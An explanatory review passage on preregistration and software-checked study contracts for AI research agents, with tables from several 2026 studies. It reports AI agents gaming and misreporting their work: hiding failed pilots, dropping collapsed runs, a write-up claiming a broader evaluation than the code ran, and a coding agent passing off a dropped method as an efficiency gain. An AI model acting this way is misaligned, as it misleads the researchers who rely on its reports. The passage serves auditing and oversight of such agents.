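| In an open-ended coding session | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |

The winning program also did well on new data, so its advantage was not just luck on the first test. But more than half of its gain did not carry over to other versions of the idea. A paper that credited the whole gain to the idea would overstate the idea's effect, even if the code and data were exactly as registered.

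The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The median difference was only 0.03 points in the first row and 0.02 in the second. When the researchers counted only faithful programs in the coding sessions, removing one task reduced the average difference from 0.33 to 0.01. They found no clear evidence that averaging several programs leads to a better choice of idea than using one. The agents all used one model family and the tasks were small, so the effect could differ with other models or larger tasks.

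The results help explain why rerunning a program is a poor substitute for writing another. Suppose researchers write *J* programs for an idea and train each with *K* random seeds. If programs differ with standard deviation *σ*ₘ and seeds with *σ*ᵣ, the variance of the average score is

*σ*ₘ²/*J* + *σ*ᵣ²/(*JK*)

If the standard deviation is 1 point between programs (*σ*ₘ) and 0.3 points between seeds of the same program (*σ*ᵣ), one program with five seeds gives a standard error of about 1.0 point, while five programs with one seed each give about 0.5. Extra seeds reduce only the part of the error that comes from *σ*ᵣ. In this study, between 69% and 83% of programs had the same accuracy on all three seeds, so more seeds would often have added little.

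This matters most when a result is close to a registered threshold. If an idea gains 5.5 points on average and programs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single program will miss a 5-point threshold about 31% of the time, and the average of five programs will miss it about 13% of the time. A single pass or failure near the threshold is therefore poor evidence of whether the idea works.

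### The choices a registration should list

A registration exposes a change only if it records the choice that changed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 such choices in seven groups. The June proposal is about experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as tests of whether they share human biases, but a research agent that studies language models faces the same choices. The last column applies these choices to the honesty experiment.

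| Group | Choices | How an agent could get a better result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, sampling settings, token budget, base or fine-tuned | Switch to another model after the first shows no change |
| Tools and environment | Memory, tools, system message, number of agents, timing of requests | Remind only the fine-tuned model of its earlier answers |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, length, retrieved documents, order | Reword the pressure until the model resists it |
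| Design | Tasks, test items, number of samples | Drop the dialogues that show no improvement |
| Processing of answers | Parsing, refusals, validity rules, retries | Count refusals as truthful |
| Analysis | Outcome, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of metrics, exclusions | Replace truthfulness with trivia accuracy |
| Reporting | Omitted conditions, hypotheses written afterwards, hidden pilots | Leave out the prompts that failed |

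To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one well above the usual human range. Some of this variation may be real, since models can differ in how susceptible they are. But a researcher who reported only a few versions could claim strong anchoring or none.

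Vaccaro's template asks for exact model versions, complete prompts, rules for excluding answers and the history of pilot tests. Without that history, an agent could try fifteen prompts and register only the one that worked. Human researchers have to be trusted to report their pilots honestly, but a supervisor can check a research agent's pilots in its trajectory, provided that the trajectory is complete and starts before the registration.

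### Does registration hinder exploration?

Vaccaro argues that low-cost experiments need registration more, because it is easier to search for a favourable version. This is a reply to the objection that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The argument is persuasive for the experiment behind a paper's main claim, but weaker for every small trial along the way, where registering the trial could take longer than running it.

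A more serious worry is that fixed plans discourage unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro proposes allowing exploration but labeling it. Ning and colleagues did this in their study. They specified their main tests in advance, froze their selections 73 seconds before the final evaluation began, and marked later analyses as additions. One of those additions, which a rule against unplanned analysis would have excluded, showed how much the results depended on a single task.

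Labelling does not solve every problem with registering first. Kanke's agents could not run pilots before registering, and about two in five of their sound experiments produced no informative evidence. A short pilot might have shown some of the agents that the effect was absent at that scale. For such cases, Vaccaro suggests a staged registration with rules for adapting the design. For example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researchers add a fixed amount of context, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a prepared set.

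Registration might also push agents towards conventional ideas, because those are easier to specify for another model. Only 5% of the experiments in Kanke's study opened a new direction, while 66% built on the paper and 24% checked one of its claims. But every agent had to register, so the split may reflect how the models usually choose experiments. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare agents with and without the registration requirement.

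A reasonable compromise is to let an agent explore freely, then have it register the experiment that will support its main claim and run that experiment on new data. In the honesty example, it could try role-play, dialogues and trivia before choosing a measure. Its registration should include the researcher's original question, word for word, and someone should compare the measure with that question before another model runs the experiment. (Machine-checked approval and rules for permitted changes are a further safeguard.)

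## Checking the executed study against the approved one

A registration exposes a changed experiment only if someone compares the two, which takes a lot of time when a study has hundreds of runs. In an October 2026 paper, Waks and Glocker propose a kind of registration that software can check. A person approves a structured description of the study, the study contract, and a program compares it with the records of what ran. (Yu and colleagues also use contracts, but theirs take the intended method from a published paper.)

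### The eight parts of a study contract

The last column applies the contract to the invented honesty experiment.

| Part | What it fixes | In the honesty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Question and claim scope | What the study asks and the broadest conclusion it may support | Does fine-tuning reduce lying in this kind of dialogue? |
| Data | The exact datasets and versions | Version 2 of the 1,000 pressured dialogues |
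| Arms | What the study compares | The model before and after fine-tuning |
| Metrics and decision rules | What to count and what result would pass | The share of truthful answers must rise by 5 points |
| Expected runs | Every run that should take place | Both models, three random seeds each |
| Evidence obligations | The files and checks that a claim needs | The model's answers to the same questions without pressure |
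| Authority | Who may approve the study, and what they have approved | The researcher's authenticated approval |
| Adaptation policy | Changes the agent may make on its own | It may retry a crashed run but not replace the dialogues |

The agent can read the contract and propose revisions, but only an authenticated person can approve them, and a "yes" typed into the chat doesn't count as approval.

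Approval also has to cover the code. The system computes a digest, a short string that changes if the file changes. The approval records digests for the study description and for the compiler, the program that turns the description into instructions for individual runs. Those instructions and their results come next in the chain. If someone edits the description or swaps the compiler after approval, the digests no longer match and the approval is no longer valid.

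Matching digests don't show that the compiler translated the study correctly, because a wrong translation has a valid digest too. Someone has to compare the study before and after translation. Similarly, in *FARS* (2026), a fully automated research system, a separate review agent compares the execution plan with the research proposal and sends the plan back until it approves it. Digests also can't show that the recorded results are genuine, so Waks and Glocker assume that the agent can't edit the records on their way to the checker.

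### Six ways to change a study without lying

Waks and Glocker list six routes by which the executed study can depart from the approved one, none of which requires deception:

1. The plan leaves a choice open, such as how to split the data, and the agent makes it after seeing the data.
2. A person approves one version of the study, but a later edit to the settings causes another version to run.
3. A scientific change passes as an engineering change.
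4. Failed or cancelled runs disappear from the totals, and successful retries take their place.
5. The write-up extends a result beyond what the study tested, for example from one benchmark to a whole population.
6. Nobody can reconstruct the study without the agent's private chat or memory.

They did not test how often agents take these routes, but some cases in earlier studies match them. Rasheed and colleagues describe one in which The AI Scientist planned to try several values of a setting *k* in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts. After revisions, the code effectively tested only one value, but the write-up still described the broader evaluation.

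Engineering changes can be hard to separate from scientific ones. Moving files to another folder is normally harmless, but changing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once) can affect how the model learns, even though it looks just as technical. Waks and Glocker therefore want each contract to state whether the batch size may change, instead of relying on a general list of safe settings. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent likewise presented dropping the tree search as an efficiency gain.

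### When 20 of 24 planned runs reach the report

Waks and Glocker illustrate missing runs with a study that has 24 planned runs but results from only 20. Suppose the study compares a new training method with an old one, using the same 12 random seeds for each. The new method collapses on two seeds, where its accuracy is 50% (an invented figure), no better than guessing. The agent drops those two seeds from both methods and reports the other ten.

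| Runs included | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 reported seeds | 72% | 74% |
| All 12 planned seeds | 72% | 70% |

With all 24 runs included, the new method averages (10 × 74 + 2 × 50)/12 = 70, which is 2 points worse than the other method. The report shows a 2-point gain instead, and its comparison looks fair because it uses the same ten seeds for both methods.

Under a study contract, the system lists all 24 runs before the first one starts, and the final record must account for each of them. An average can still leave out some runs, depending on why they failed. If a power cut had stopped the same runs, leaving out the two seeds would reduce precision but wouldn't favour either method. The contract therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for each kind of failure. A retry counts as another attempt at the same planned run. Otherwise the agent could repeat the collapsed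 runs until they worked and record only the successes.

An experiment on a simulated marketplace shows why the list has to be made before the run. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) committed to a list of 30 transactions between AI buyers and sellers before running any model. Each transaction then produced a signed record linked to the previous one. When they withheld the last record, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, so the signatures alone could not show that one was missing. Their verifier compared the chain with the list and reported that it could not confirm complete coverage. It would not have detected a transaction missing from the original list.

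### Identical packages, different plans

A reviewer can't detect some departures from an approved plan by reading only the finished work. Suppose two researchers commission the same honesty experiment. One approves a plan that requires a second person to label every answer, and the other approves a plan that makes this step optional. Their agents deliver identical packages, with the same code, results and claim and no file of second labels, but only the first study departs from its approved plan.

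A judge who sees only the packages can't tell the studies apart, so a fixed rule must give both the same verdict. A judge who decides partly at random will reject each with the same probability, *p*. The chance of being right is *p* for the first study and 1 − *p* for the second, which averages to 1/2 whatever *p* is. A more capable model would face the same problem and should abstain or ask for the plan.

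Zhu and Chang state the general condition. Let *φ*(*τ*) be the evidence that remains from an execution *τ*, and let *c*(*τ*) be the truth of a claim about it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim only if, for any two possible executions,

*φ*(*τ*₁) = *φ*(*τ*₂) implies *c*(*τ*₁) = *c*(*τ*₂)

The two packages fail this condition for the claim "this study followed its approved plan".

The argument applies only when the deciding fact is missing from the package. If a paper claims that a diagnostic model works in hospitals everywhere but reports data from one hospital, a reader can see the problem without any plan. For such cases, Waks and Glocker give the contract a different purpose, to set the broadest claim allowed and block anything broader. The argument also doesn't justify preferring a rule-based program to a person or a language model, both of which could read the plan.

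### Eight altered studies and 18 judges

Waks and Glocker tested this on eight small study packages of their own, planting one fault in a copy of each. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages one at a time, without access to the approved contract. The models could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain.

| Planted fault | Judges who flagged it, out of 18 |
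|---|---|
| Digests of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
| The compared methods got different seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| A claim of general validity rests on internal evidence | 17 |
| The list of files for reconstructing the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The executed workload differs materially from the approved one | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded digest | 16 |
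| The package does not state how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required metric file is missing | 1 |

The judges flagged 104 of the 144 altered cases. They flagged 101 of 108 cases (94%) for the six faults that left a contradiction in the package, but 3 of 36 (8%) for the two that left only a gap.

No judge called an altered package clean. Of the 40 altered cases the judges did not flag, 32 were abstentions and eight were technical failures. The judges raised one false alarm in 144 judgments of unaltered packages, a much lower rate than Luo and colleagues found for their auditor. But they also abstained on 63 of the unaltered cases, so an abstention is only weak evidence of a fault.

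The results fit the identical-packages argument, but the instructions to the judges could also explain part of the gap. The prompt listed an undeclared data split and a missing required metric file among the defects to look for. It also included the rule that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and an instruction to abstain if information was lacking. A judge who followed these closely would tend to abstain on the two faults that the judges missed. The data-split case also fits the argument poorly, because a reviewer can reasonably object to an undeclared split without knowing the plan.

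A rule-based checker caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. However, it had the approved contract, and for each pair it applied a rule written for that pair's fault. Its perfect score shows that the rules worked on these examples, but not that rules are better than language models. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this and propose comparing the two with the same information, but they have not done so. Kanke's model auditors had the registered plan and caught most of the planted defects, so models may do well when given what a researcher approved.

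### Changing the plan after approval

One objection is that good researchers adapt their plans. If a contract fixes every step, an agent that discovers a flaw halfway through must either finish a useless experiment or break the contract.

Waks and Glocker reply that the contract should fix the rules for changing the study, but not every step in advance. The contract's adaptation policy lists the decisions the agent may make in response to results, the options it may search, when it may stop, and when it may add or drop runs. Any other change needs a new approval, or becomes an exploratory study that supports a weaker claim. Vaccaro's staged registration is based on the same idea.

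Medicine has a precedent in the European Medicines Agency's guidance *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, which covers trials that change their design partway through, in prespecified ways, based on an interim analysis. The idea is mostly untested for research agents. The prototype enforces rules for starting and retrying runs, which Waks and Glocker tried in one integration test. Rules for stopping early have been described but not implemented.

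In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on real equipment in a chemistry laboratory. They let an agent choose which samples to measure while screening chemicals for making a dye. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted samples and a limit of 20 injections into the instrument, and the agent could work alone within these limits. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results without a message from the researcher.

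About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit to 30 injections. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was written directly into the campaign record without going through approval. This was not silent drift, since a person requested the change and Liu and colleagues report it. The agent made only 20 injections anyway. But a checker that compared the run with the edited record would have found nothing wrong, even though nobody had formally approved the new limit. A contract system needs an easy way to amend approved plans, or people with good reasons for a change will work around it.

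### Xcientist's trail from idea to claim

A contract also depends on records that connect each claim to the run behind it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that logging every model call is not enough, because a claim can still cite the wrong evidence. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Xcientist, a research system that keeps such connections throughout a project. It stores the passages behind an idea, divides the idea into components and records which code implements each one. Every stage has a contract listing the required outputs, and a separate validator checks the files before the next stage begins. Failed checks and repairs stay in the record.

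Wang and colleagues use "claim drift" to mean an unresolved mismatch between a source and the idea it supports, between the idea and the code, or between the experiment and the conclusion. A design change is not drift if the agent updates its claims to match. Missing records make a claim unverifiable but don't prove a mismatch.

One Xcientist project shows a mismatch between idea and code. The task was to add corrections to the predictions of Graph WaveNet, an existing traffic-forecasting model. The first version replaced the model instead, and the average error rose from 1.588 to 1.723. Later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the corrections, and the final one reduced the error to 1.556. The system's records did not prevent the replacement, but they kept the poor result in the design's history, so a reader can see that it came from a different experiment.

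A language model audited the claims of Xcientist and three other systems in three research areas. Wang and colleagues then had another model search more widely for evidence on the claims the first audit could not verify. The table combines the two rounds and counts a claim once for each link it depends on.

| System | Links checked | Unverifiable at first | Still unverifiable after the wider search | Confirmed mismatches after both rounds |
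|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 | 9 | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 | 9 | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 | 7 | 23 (19%) |
| Xcientist | 362 | 26 | 3 | 4 (1%) |

Xcientist's main advantage is that an auditor can find its evidence more easily. Half of the other systems' links were unverifiable at first, but the wider search found support for 113 of those 172, so the evidence often existed. Xcientist also had fewer confirmed mismatches, but that comparison is less certain because each system made different claims and Xcientist's developers designed the audit. People reviewed 20 of the first audit's labels and changed six, all to "supported", partly because they could look up more evidence.

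The reviewed cases also show that a code digest needs to be tied to a specific run. For one EvoScientist result, the auditors had copies of the source code with matching digests, but nothing tied the run to the code as it stood at the time, so the claim remained unverifiable. For an InternAgent-1.5 result, reviewers recovered records made for the runs and matched them to digests of the code, which settled the question.

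Xcientist derives its contracts from an idea it developed itself, whereas Waks and Glocker require a person to approve the study. None of the three links in the audit compares the idea with the researcher's original question, so an agent that changed the question at the start could still pass all three.

### When the contract names the wrong measure

Human approval does not solve this if the person approves a poor proxy. As with a registration, an agent can perfectly follow a contract that specifies trivia accuracy without measuring honesty. Waks and Glocker say their check covers whether a study followed its contract, not whether its result is true.

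Weak criteria can look precise. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that checks a task's contract before the run and its files afterwards. In a test with eight tasks, there were eight false reports of success with prompting alone, two with only the final check, and none with both checks. But the sample contract for training CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5. A model that assigns equal probability to every caption in a batch of *B* has a loss of ln *B*, or about 4.6 for a batch of 100, so a model that had learned nothing could meet this criterion.

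Checking only that the required tests were run can also miss a test that doesn't work. Xcientist's contracts require an experiment that disables each component to show what it contributes. In its project on heat equations, the system skipped training one component but left that component's random or frozen output in the final prediction. Performance collapsed, and the system concluded that the component was essential. The auditors rejected this conclusion because adding a bad prediction is different from removing the component.

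The person approving a contract also has to understand what it will enforce. Zhu and Chang tested this by giving their specification to a language model and asking for the correct verdicts on 11 cases. The model's answer matched their verifier's in only three cases, and they concluded that the specification was still ambiguous. The result is tentative because they used only one model and had changed the procedure after a failed first attempt.

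Rewarding agents for passing contract checks could make weak contracts more common, because an agent could propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. To test for this, Waks and Glocker suggest fixing the task and the claim the study must support, keeping a record of every abandoned attempt, and measuring scientific usefulness separately from whether the contract checks passed.
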